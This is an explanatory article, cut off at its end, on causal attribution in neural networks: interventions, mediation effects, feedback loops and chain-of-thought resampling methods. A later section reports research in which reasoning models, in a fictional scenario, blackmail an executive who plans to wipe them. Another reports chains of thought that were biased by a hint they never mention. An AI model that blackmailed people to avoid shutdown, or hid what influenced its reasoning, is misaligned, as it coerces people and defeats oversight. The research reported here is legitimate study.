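# Causal attribution in neural networks: why it is hard, and what it means for explaining model behaviour

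## What does it mean for one part of a network to cause its output?

Causal attribution is the attempt to identify which part of a system caused something the system did. In a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, this means tracing an output back to particular numbers inside the program and the connections between them. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal workings of trained networks to explain their behaviour.

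A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb could have different causes inside the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes two. The network may represent how toxic the request is and refuse on that basis, or it may react to a surface feature that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of certain demographic groups. Developers have good reason to find out which, because a network that relies on the surface feature is likely to refuse some harmless questions and to answer harmful ones that are worded in unfamiliar ways.

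### What a transformer is made of

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit its training examples. After training, every run from input to output, called a forward pass, uses the same weights, but the activations depend on the input.

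Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformer networks, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and output a probability for every token that might come next. The chatbot software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A refusal therefore begins as a difference in probabilities. After a request for bomb-making instructions, the network gives a token like "Sorry" a much higher probability than a token like "Sure".

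Between input and output, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, the model keeps a running list of numbers at each token position, the residual stream. The stream starts as a numerical code for the token itself, and each layer adds to it twice:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. One word can influence what the network computes at another only through these heads. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Roughly, heads move information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and supply stored facts. Neurons,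 heads and MLP layers are all components of the network.

Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the stream's final value is the initial embedding plus the output of every component. Components are therefore very densely connected. For example, a head in the twentieth layer is directly influenced by every head and MLP in the first nineteen.

### Causes as handles

As Mueller and colleagues recount, the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without it. This definition gives no method for finding out what would have happened. Manipulability theories, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, connect causation to experiment by holding that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

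The words "in the right way" are important. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this distinction between observing and intervening exact using causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it. An intervention replaces that equation with a chosen value, which removes all arrows into the variable, and everything after it is recomputed. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Seeing the needle at "low" raises the probability of a storm, but do(needle = low) does not change it.

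The philosopher James Woodward sets conditions on how X is changed. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X, as happens when the act of taking a pill makes patients feel better. The causes of the intervention must not affect the outcome by another route either, and the outcome's other causes must stay as they were. Medical researchers spend heavily to approximate these conditions. In a network, a line of code that overwrites one activation meets all of them, at least when X is that single activation. If X is something like "how harmful the request appears", editing the numbers that encode it may also alter other things they encode.

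A network's computation already defines its causal graph. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the input text as the external conditions, the activations as the variables, and the network's arithmetic as the equations that relate them.

### Three claims about a refusal

"This activation causes refusal" can mean several things. Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies each one to refusal.

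The lowest rung is association, which means that A and B tend to occur together. Suppose a pattern of activations in one layer appears on prompts the model refuses but not on prompts it answers. An observer could predict refusal by reading that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pattern like this. Earlier researchers had seen that activations on harmful, refused prompts form one cluster and activations on harmless, accepted prompts form another. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together in such data, so the clusters might reflect either one or a mixture of both.

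The second rung is intervention, which tests whether changing A changes B. Zhao and colleagues steered their models by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a "direction", to the activations during a forward pass. One direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Another tended to produce refusals directly, without reversing the model's assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues also report that models sometimes refuse requests they internally represent as harmless. Observing the clusters alone could not have separated the effects of the two directions. Still, showing that a direction controls refusal under the tested conditions does not establish that it is *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues caution that other, undiscovered structures in the same model may also matter to refusal.

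The third rung concerns counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. They take the form "in this case, B would have differed had A differed". *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the statistical frameworks, explains that interventional questions, on the second rung, concern a whole population, while counterfactual questions concern a single individual, given what actually happened to it. Averages can obscure this difference. An edit that raises the refusal rate from 20 to 60 per cent over a thousand prompts may also have turned some refusals into compliance, and we cannot tell from the two percentages which prompts those were. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) makes a claim about individual cases. It examined 13 cases in which a model refused a request but not a reworked version of it, and found that putting back the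 activations from the refused version restored refusal in 12.

### Three neurons by hand

A very small network shows what an intervention measures. It has one input, x, which stands for the amount of dangerous vocabulary in a request, and three neurons:

A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, A − 1)

C = A + 3B

C is the refusal score, and the network refuses whenever C is above 2.5. For a request with x = 2, A is 2, B is 1 and C is 5, so the network refuses. To measure how much of this is due to A, an experimenter can set A to zero and either recompute B or keep it at 1.

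| Experiment | A | B | C | Change in C | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2 | 1 | 5 | – | yes |
| Set A to 0, let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | no |
| Set A to 0, hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | yes |
| Keep A at 2, set B to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | no |

The total effect of the change in A is the change in output through all routes, here −5. The direct effect is the change through the route that bypasses every other component, here −2. The indirect effect is the remaining −3, which is how much the score changes if A stays as it was but B takes the value it would have had after the change in A. McGrath and colleagues apply the same definitions to language models. Whether the network refused "because of A" depends on which effect the speaker means, since cutting all of A's influence ends the refusal but cutting only its direct influence does not.

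A also has no single fixed effect on C. If A is set to 1 instead of 0, the score still falls by 4, so the first half of the reduction in A accounts for four fifths of the total drop. On a milder request, with x = 1, neuron B is already inactive, and setting A to 0 lowers the score by only 1, all of it through A's direct effect. A claim about the size of an effect therefore has to include the input, the old value and the new value.

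In the table, we can say that 40 per cent of the effect is direct and 60 per cent runs through B only because C is a sum, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If C is instead the product of A and B, the ordinary score is 2, and it falls to 0 whether we set A to zero with B held fixed, set B to zero with A held fixed, or set A to zero and let everything recompute. The direct and indirect effects each equal the total effect, so the shares add up to 200 per cent. This complication is common because attention heads routinely multiply activations by one another.

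The direct effect in the table holds B at the value it had in the ordinary run. Pearl (2013, first published in 2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this the natural direct effect and contrasts it with the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter can hold the other variables at any level. The two effects can differ completely. Pearl imagines a drug that helps a patient only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If aspirin is held at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin is held at some positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. We use the natural direct effect for attribution and the controlled direct effect to decide what to prescribe.

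Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they require observing the same patient both treated and untreated. A network can be run on the same prompt many times, with no run affecting the next. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) was an early paper to use this property. It studied gender bias in language models by treating individual neurons as mediators, the intermediate steps through which the input affects the output.

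Joshi and colleagues consider most third-rung (counterfactual) claims about language models very hard to verify, even though repeatability would seem to make them easy to check. The difficulty depends on what the claim mentions. One more forward pass is enough to check "Had this activation been zero, 'Sorry' would have been less likely", though the result holds only for that prompt. Checking "Had the network not registered the request as harmful, it would have complied" requires a defensible account of which activations register the request as harmful and what should stay fixed while they change.

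### Complete access and no explanation

Few objects of science are as open to experiment as a neural network. In his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah observes that neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, with little choice as to which, and for a limited number of stimuli. Researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network on millions of inputs. Economists are worse off than neuroscientists because they can seldom set a variable at all. McGrath and colleagues describe studying a network as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model with certainty, can read every variable at once, and can intervene quickly and without limit.

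Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for every output. The full calculation therefore explains why a chatbot refused a request, but in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, it involves about seven billion unlabelled weights. That explanation is true but no one can use it, while a short, usable one such as "It refused because the request was dangerous" may be false.

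Researchers lack a description of a network's computation that is at once short, true and usable by a developer to predict what the model will do on the next prompt or after the next edit. They look for one with tools such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, and causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct summary of a complicated system. Several features of networks make this difficult. Influence runs only forwards within a single forward pass, but each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so its outputs are both effects of earlier activations and causes of later ones. Small errors about each step in a long chain can add up to a large error about the whole. When several components can each do the same job, removing one may change almost nothing, even if it was contributing a lot. Researchers also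 have to choose which variables to use, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and a single concept often spreads over many neurons.

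## Why do feedback loops blur cause and effect?

A feedback loop is a path of influence from a variable back to itself. For example, anxiety keeps people awake, and lack of sleep makes them more anxious. When someone is both anxious and short of sleep, each can be a cause of the other. Such loops occur in many sciences. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) lists price, supply and demand in economics, gene regulation in biology, and climate feedback. The standard theory of causal graphs nevertheless excludes loops by requiring that no sequence of arrows return to its starting point.

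### Two equations in a loop

Let X be a person's anxiety and Y their lack of sleep, both counted from their usual levels, and suppose that

X = aY + u

Y = bX + v

Here a is how much anxiety one extra unit of sleeplessness adds, and b is how much sleeplessness one extra unit of anxiety adds. The disturbances u and v stand for everything else, such as a bad week at work (u) or a noisy street (v). They vary independently of each other and have equal variance. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = abX + av + u, and solving for X and then for Y gives

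X = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

Y = (v + bu) / (1 − ab)

Each variable depends on both disturbances, and both answers contain the factor 1/(1 − ab), which adds up the effects of repeated trips round the loop. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, a bad week that directly adds one unit of anxiety also adds 0.8 units of sleeplessness, which add another 0.4 units of anxiety. Further trips round the loop bring the total increase in anxiety to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 units. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of causal models with loops, and its supplement gives the same kind of sum for linear equations with any number of variables. The total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths, including those that go round the loop many times, provided that the effects die away as the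 paths get longer.

Now suppose a researcher who doesn't know the equations surveys thousands of people and fits a straight line that predicts Y from X. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The factor 1/(1 − ab) appears squared in both and cancels, which leaves

slope = (a + b) / (1 + a²) = 1.3 / 1.25 = 1.04

The true effect of X on Y is 0.8. The line overstates it by 30 per cent because its slope also includes some of the influence that runs from sleep to anxiety. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. When the two influences have opposite signs, the slope can even have the wrong sign. With a = −0.9 and b = 0.3, for example, it is −0.33. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026), a paper about engineered systems, also shows that fitting a line to data from a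 working loop can get the sign of an effect wrong.

In a graph without loops, a gap between the slope in the data and the effect of an intervention means that the influence runs the other way or that the two variables share a hidden cause, as the barometer and the storm do. In the loop above, the gap between 1.04 and 0.8 arises without any hidden cause. Bongers and colleagues know of no simple test for a hidden common cause of two variables in the same loop.

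### Strong causes with no correlation

Setting a = 0.8 and b = −0.8 makes a + b zero, so the slope and the correlation are both zero, although each variable strongly affects the other. For example, let X be the temperature of a room with a thermostat and Y the heater's output. The heater warms the room, so a is positive, and a warm room makes the thermostat turn the heater down, so b is negative. One unit of sunshine raises the temperature by 0.61 and lowers the heater's output by 0.49. A one-unit surge in the heater raises its output by 0.61 and the temperature by 0.49. Warmth therefore goes with low heating on sunny days and with high heating on days with a surge, and over many days the two patterns cancel. Desai and colleagues find the same cancellation at b = −a in a loop that runs continuously under random noise.

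Exact cancellation looks like a coincidence, since changing b to −0.7 brings back a small correlation of 0.06. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that causally connected variables in a control system can be uncorrelated without such a coincidence. Kennaway simulated a controller that changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between a variable's target and its current value, while a slow random disturbance also affects the variable. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the output and the controlled variable was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller had no sensor for the disturbance. In a house, the heater's output would follow the weather almost perfectly and seem unrelated to the indoor temperature.

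In Kennaway's simulation, the correlation between the error in temperature and the heater's output stays at zero when the controller's settings change. His controller changes the heater's output at a rate proportional to the error. In the long run, a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its rate of change, because it passes through each level about as often on the way up as on the way down. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data assume that such zero correlations do not occur by accident, so they would miss the connection between the error and the output.

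Experiments on such a system can also mislead people who don't know about the controller. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for the part of the furnace that detects candles.

### Cutting the loop

Like any intervention, clamping X at a chosen value x removes X's equation. This breaks the loop and leaves only Y = bx + v. In the anxiety example, changing the clamped value of X from 0 to 1 raises the average of Y by 0.8, which is b. Finding the coefficient a requires a separate experiment that clamps Y.

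Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces this idea to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo on the same kind of equations. Haavelmo showed that the coefficient in such an equation is generally not the slope in the data. To explain what it does mean, he imagined a government that adjusts its spending to keep national income at a chosen level, while consumption and investment still follow their usual equations. The coefficient describes what would happen under that policy. Its meaning was still disputed in 1992, when the economist Arthur Goldberger read the coefficient as the effect on Y "if x were fixed", and the statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it could not mean this because it did not match the data. Pearl thinks both were correct, since the coefficient has a causal meaning but no meaning as a statistical summary.

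Clamping X does not answer every practical question about the loop. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, three reasonable ways of asking how much anxiety matters for sleep give different numbers:

| What is compared | Difference in X | Difference in Y |
|---|---|---|
| People whose anxiety happens to differ by one unit | 1 | 1.04 |
| Anxiety clamped one unit higher | 1 | 0.8 |
| One extra unit of stress at work, loop left running | 1.67 | 1.33 |

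A doctor who wants to know how much better patients would sleep with less stress at work needs the last row, because their anxiety will be free to change. The same row also gives b without clamping anything. Stress at work affects sleep only through anxiety in this model, so b is 1.33 divided by 1.67, or 0.8. Statisticians call such a disturbance an instrument, and Desai and colleagues use one to recover an effect that the fitted line misestimates.

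In physical systems, clamping may also be hard. A thermostat counteracts attempts to set the room's temperature by other means. Kennaway points out that an experimenter either overpowers the controller, which puts it in a state it would rarely be in otherwise, or fails to set the variable and only adds another disturbance. He recommends using this resistance as evidence. If a push that should move a variable hardly moves it, something is probably controlling that variable, and the next step is to look for whatever changed to oppose the push.

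### Unrolling the loop

The other way out is to give each variable a date. Today's anxiety depends on last night's sleep, and tonight's sleep depends on today's anxiety:

X on day t = a × (Y on day t − 1) + u

Y on day t = b × (X on day t) + v

No variable now influences itself, and all arrows point forwards in time. Suppose a person starts at their usual levels, and from day 1 a stressful job adds one unit to u every day, while v stays at zero.

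| Day | Anxiety (X) | Sleeplessness (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| Much later | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The last row gives the solution to the original pair of equations. We can also use the table to answer ordinary causal questions. For example, an extra unit of anxiety on Monday adds 0.8 units of sleeplessness that night, 0.32 on Tuesday night and 0.13 on Wednesday night.

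Bongers and colleagues likewise regard the processes behind such loops as loop-free over time. In their view, loops appear when a model approximates the process or describes only the state it settles into. Kalinin (2026) argues in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* that in physical systems where influence takes time to travel, a loop at a single instant results from leaving time out of the model.

Unrolling, however, adds many variables. Two daily variables become 730 over a year, and the chains between them grow long enough to cause other problems. Unrolling also requires measurements frequent enough to follow the loop. If stress at work lasts for months and the researcher surveys people once a year, nearly everyone will have reached the bottom row of the table, and the fitted slope will be 1.04 again. Infrequent measurement can even hide a connection completely. Kennaway's example is a capacitor,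 an electrical part in which the current depends only on how fast the voltage is changing. When the voltage varies randomly and the measurements are far enough apart, the two sets of readings look like unrelated noise.

Kalinin goes further and argues that settling can erase the direction of causation. At equilibrium, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey PV = nRT, which doesn't specify which variable causes which. Compressing the gas makes the pressure the effect, while heating it in a cylinder with a free piston makes the volume the effect. On this view, the question "does pressure cause volume?" has no answer until we specify the experiment.

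### Loops with several answers or none

Researchers who can't unroll a loop have to work with the states in which it settles, and there may be none or more than one. In the pair of equations above, the solution divides by zero when ab = 1. Bongers and colleagues give the simplest case, X = Y and Y = X, which holds for any number as long as both variables have the same value. Changing the first equation to X = Y + 1 leaves no solution.

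Suppose a baker and a butcher have neighbouring shops, and each opens only when the other does. Both open and both closed are equally stable, so we need the shops' history, not just the rule, to explain why they are open today. If the baker instead opens only when the butcher is closed, while the butcher opens only when the baker is open, no arrangement satisfies both, and the shops keep opening and closing without settling.

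An intervention can leave a model with no solution, or with several, even if the model had exactly one before. The supplement to Bongers and colleagues' paper contains a pair of equations whose only solution is X = 0 and Y = 1. If we clamp X at any value other than 0, the second equation requires Y to equal Y + 1, which is impossible. If we clamp Y at 5 instead, X can be either 2 or −2. The question "What would X have been if Y had been 5?" therefore has two answers, and nothing in the model favours either one.

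Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of "simple" models, in which any subset of the equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, whatever values the other variables take. Every intervention and counterfactual in such a model has a single, well-defined answer. The anxiety model is simple whenever ab is not 1. Particular questions can still have definite answers in some models outside the class. In the supplement's model of a market, for example, if demand falls by two units for each unit rise in price, then ten more units of supply would have lowered the price by exactly five. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, 2025) extends the theory of counterfactuals in loops to interventions that shift or rescale a variable's response instead of replacing it.

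Even when the equations have a unique solution, the system may never reach the state it describes. With a = 2 and b = 1, solving the equations gives the absurd result that one unit of extra stress changes anxiety by −1. Day by day, anxiety goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing. Desai and colleagues treat uniqueness and convergence as separate conditions, since a loop may have only one possible resting state and still not move towards it. They give the example of a digital thermostat tuned to react too strongly, so that its valve swings back and forth from one reading to the next. Its resting state is the same as before, so a model that contains only resting states would miss the swings.

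### The howling loudspeaker

David Lewis discussed feedback in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), using the example of a public address system turned up until it howls. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the howl keeps itself going. Although it is trivially true that there would have been no howl without the howl, the howl cannot cause itself under Lewis's counterfactual definition of causal dependence, because a cause and its effect must be distinct events.

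Lewis divided the howl into short parts. Each part except the first depends on an earlier one, so the howl causes itself "piecemeal", which he accepted only as a derivative sense of causing. Two long events can cause each other in the same way. Each part of the sound in the air sustains a later part of the signal in the wires, which sustains a later part of the sound. This is the philosophical counterpart of unrolling the loop, and it makes sense of the claim that a year of anxiety and a year of bad sleep caused each other.

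We cannot divide the responsibility between the two influences by removing each in turn. In the stressful-job example, sleeplessness settles at 1.33. It would be 0 if anxiety did not affect sleep, and 0.8 if sleep did not affect anxiety. By this measure, the first influence accounts for all of the sleeplessness and the second for 40 per cent, so the shares add up to 140 per cent.

Lewis also explained why large counterfactuals are less reliable than small ones. Suppose a depression causes a wave of bankruptcies. Some of the bankrupt firms were founded because of the depression, so it is unclear whether to imagine them existing without it. The further a supposition departs from what happened, Lewis wrote, "the more we lose control over our counterfactuals", because there are more choices about what to hold fixed and no agreed way to make them. It is much easier to say that a certain firm would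 have survived if a certain bank had not failed. Kennaway's warning about overpowering a thermostat is the experimental version of this problem, because a large enough intervention shows how the system behaves outside its normal conditions.

### Deleting arrows until a story remains

People usually explain feedback loops with one-way stories. The essay *Causal Explanations Considered Harmful* calls this habit "causal projection", which means starting with a diagram full of loops and deleting arrows until only a one-way path from the favoured cause to the effect is left. Its main example is the journalist David Brooks's thesis that a change in Harvard's admissions policy in the 1950s replaced one American elite with another and so contributed to rising crime. The essay, which relies on a review of Brooks's book, draws a diagram in which admissions, the Vietnam War, LSD, assassinations, riots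 and civil rights all influence one another. Brooks's story is what remains after deleting one set of arrows, but deleting a different set leaves a story in which LSD caused Harvard to change its admissions policy.

Hölken (2024), in *Mechanistic Explanations in the Cognitive Sciences*, makes a related complaint that explanations of the brain tend to treat each part as a module that responds to its input in a fixed way, whatever the rest of the system is doing. He cites a 1988 experiment in which researchers deactivated neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that directs eye movements. The monkeys could still look at the spot to which those neurons responded most strongly, but when they looked at nearby targets, their eyes landed too far from that spot. This is good evidence against the idea that each neuron has a separate job, but weaker evidence against one-way causation, because a simple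 average over many neurons, with no loop, would produce the same pattern.

The essay accepts some causal stories. It proposes scoring each one by adding up the strengths of the arrows it leaves out, with a lower total meaning a better story. "Smoking causes cancer" gets a low total because the omitted arrows, such as people's tendency to smoke less as they get older, are weak.

We can test this score on the two-equation loop. Suppose we delete the arrow a, leaving a one-way story in which anxiety causes sleeplessness. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the story predicts that an extra unit of stress adds 0.8 units of sleeplessness. The true figure is 1.33, so the story misses 40 per cent of the effect. With a = 0.1 and b = 9, the deleted arrow is much weaker and the score is better, but the story predicts 9 where the true figure is 90, and so misses 90 per cent. The share it misses is always ab, the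 strength of the whole loop, which we can't work out from a alone. The size of a also depends on the units. Measuring anxiety on a scale ten times finer turns a from 0.5 into 5 and b from 0.8 into 0.08, without changing anything about the people.

The right score also depends on the question. If someone will hold anxiety fixed, deleting arrow a makes no difference, because sleeplessness changes by 0.8 per unit of anxiety with or without it.

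A better score could use the strength of each broken loop, but that requires the strengths of the arrows, which are rarely known. Fitting lines to observations won't supply them, because the loop distorts the slopes. They have to come from clamping, instrumental variables or measurements fast enough to unroll the loop, and anyone who has those can already answer many of the questions the one-way story was meant to settle. The essay's diagram of the 1960s is labelled "totally made up" and its arrows have no strengths, so we can't use the score to tell whether a story that starts with Harvard is better than one that starts with LSD.

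## Where are the feedback loops in a neural network?

Within one forward pass of a standard transformer, there are no feedback loops, although people often picture its many connected components as influencing one another in circles. A head in layer 12 at the fortieth token reads what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream at tokens 1 to 40. Its output can affect only later components, at the fortieth token or after it, so no path of influence can return to its start. In some models, such as BERT, which is used mostly to classify text, attention at each token also covers the tokens that follow it. These models have no loops either, because influence still runs only from earlier layers to later ones.

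Within a single pass, the network's equations have exactly one solution for every input and intervention, so the problem with the anxiety-and-sleep equations doesn't arise. If a causal claim about one pass is hard to establish, there must be another reason, such as long chains or duplicated work. In self-repair, later components make up part of the loss when a researcher disables an earlier one. They send nothing back to the disabled component, so this isn't a feedback loop, although it resembles a thermostat.

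Loops appear when a network runs repeatedly and each run affects the next.

### Running the same layers again

Older recurrent networks read text one token at a time and use the same weights to update a running state at every token. Looped transformers instead send the text through the same block of layers several times, and some also feed in the original input again on each round. The diagram contains a loop if we draw the block once, with an arrow from its output back to its input, but drawing a separate copy for each round gives an ordinary loop-free network with more layers.

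The copies share their weights, however, so a question about "this layer" now has several versions. Suppose each round halves the state and adds the input x:

new state = 0.5 × old state + x

With x = 1 and a starting state of 0, four rounds give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Setting the state to zero after round 3 lowers the final result by 0.875, while doing so after round 1 lowers it by only 0.125. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.175 to the final result if only the last round changes and 0.30 if every round does. Editing the stored weight changes every round, unlike overwriting an activation, which changes just one.

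*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that real looped models also often settle into a fixed cycle of states, with a stable attention pattern for each layer. Each round repeats stages of processing that an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. Once a model has settled, researchers can study one round instead of many. But settling also hides causes. In the example above, the state converges to 2 wherever it starts, so the effect of an early edit fades even though the early rounds did the same work as the later ones.

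Unrolling also multiplies the number of experiments. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies activation patching to models that pass activations, rather than words, from one reasoning step to the next. It corrupts each input token separately, altering it so that the model fails. For a three-layer model and an input of n tokens, each corruption requires 4 × (n + 9) patched runs, so a ten-token problem takes 76 runs per corruption and 760 in total.

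### Generated text as input

When a network generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop around the whole network. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, go round this loop thousands of times. Numbering the tokens unrolls the loop into a sequence without cycles, since token 500 depends only on tokens 1 to 499. But the software picks each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is therefore too little evidence for a causal claim, and that researchers should study the distribution of texts the model could have written.

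Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced the basic experiment in *Thought Anchors*. They cut a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers, then repeat this with the sentence left in. They measure the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They count only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little about the sentence's effect.

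The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one chain takes about 14,400 continuations. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation.

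An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. One of the ten problems shows why the two methods disagree. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four binary digits each suggest 20, and the model first pursued that answer. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary rather than 0110. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point misses the jump because the model had not yet carried out its plan.

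### Deleting a sentence or resampling it

Deleting a sentence and leaving the rest of the chain unchanged would take much less compute than resampling. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this along with other edits to single steps, and reports negative results. It attributes them to redundancy, since the model could recover the correct answer from other steps. But the model wrote the later steps with the deleted one in its context. If a chain says "The area is 25π" and then "Twice that is 50π", deleting the first sentence changes little because the second already contains its result. Deletion therefore measures something close to a direct effect, with the later text held fixed, whereas resampling measures the total effect.

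Resampling can also miss an important sentence, because the model may write the same thing again. If the plan to convert to decimal reappeared a few lines later in 90 of 100 continuations, the answers would hardly change and the plan would look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops reappearing, and call this number its resilience. They then compute importance using only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

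| Experiment | Later text | Why an important sentence may score low |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Unchanged | Later sentences already contain its result |
| Resample from that point | New | The model writes the same idea again |
| Resample and keep only continuations without the idea | New, but selected | The model reaches the same answer by another route |

Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe the system and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. All types of sentence looked about equally important by the simpler measure, but by the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost none. The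 KL divergence for those statements was about 0.001 to 0.003, which for a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50 per cent is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points.

The high score for plans is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stricter measure removes an idea by discarding the continuations that contain it rather than by intervention. Text that ends in blackmail nearly always contains a plan for blackmail, so discarding the continuations with a plan also discards most of those that end in blackmail. Plans would therefore score highly even if something earlier had caused both the plan and the threatening email. The result for self-preservation has independent support, since inserting sentences about self-preservation into the chain of thought also had a near-zero effect. However, Macar and colleagues note that they tested only the text, and that the network's internal processing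 may differ from it.

The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models had average effects near zero. When the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the blackmail rate fell much further, in some cases by 100 per cent. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the model's own. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that the chain of thought has little influence on the outcome.

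### Influence that builds up

A loop can also turn a slight bias into a large effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times.

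The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. No single sentence caused the wrong answer, and the text remained biased after the hint was removed.

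Other chains have a turning point, but it may be hard to recognise. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changes the chance that the model reaches the same final answer, using 50 continuations per step. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about looking for its own mistake. The first had no effect on that chance, but the second, which led it to a sign error, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Such steps were fairly rare, and other language models that read the text were poor at identifying them, especially when the final answer was correct.

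With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference is about ten percentage points when the chance is near one half. Testing hundreds of steps one by one would therefore produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead look for points where the chance moves to a new level and stays there.

They also found that switching on a small model's longer "thinking" mode raised the share of responses with a good chance of success from the first step from 24 to 61 per cent. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. The result doesn't establish this, because each continuation includes all the reasoning still to come. A model that reliably writes out a long multiplication has a high chance of success from the start, even if it needs every line. Resampling finds the steps at which the outcome was uncertain, so a necessary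 step that the model always takes scores zero.

### Agents and their surroundings

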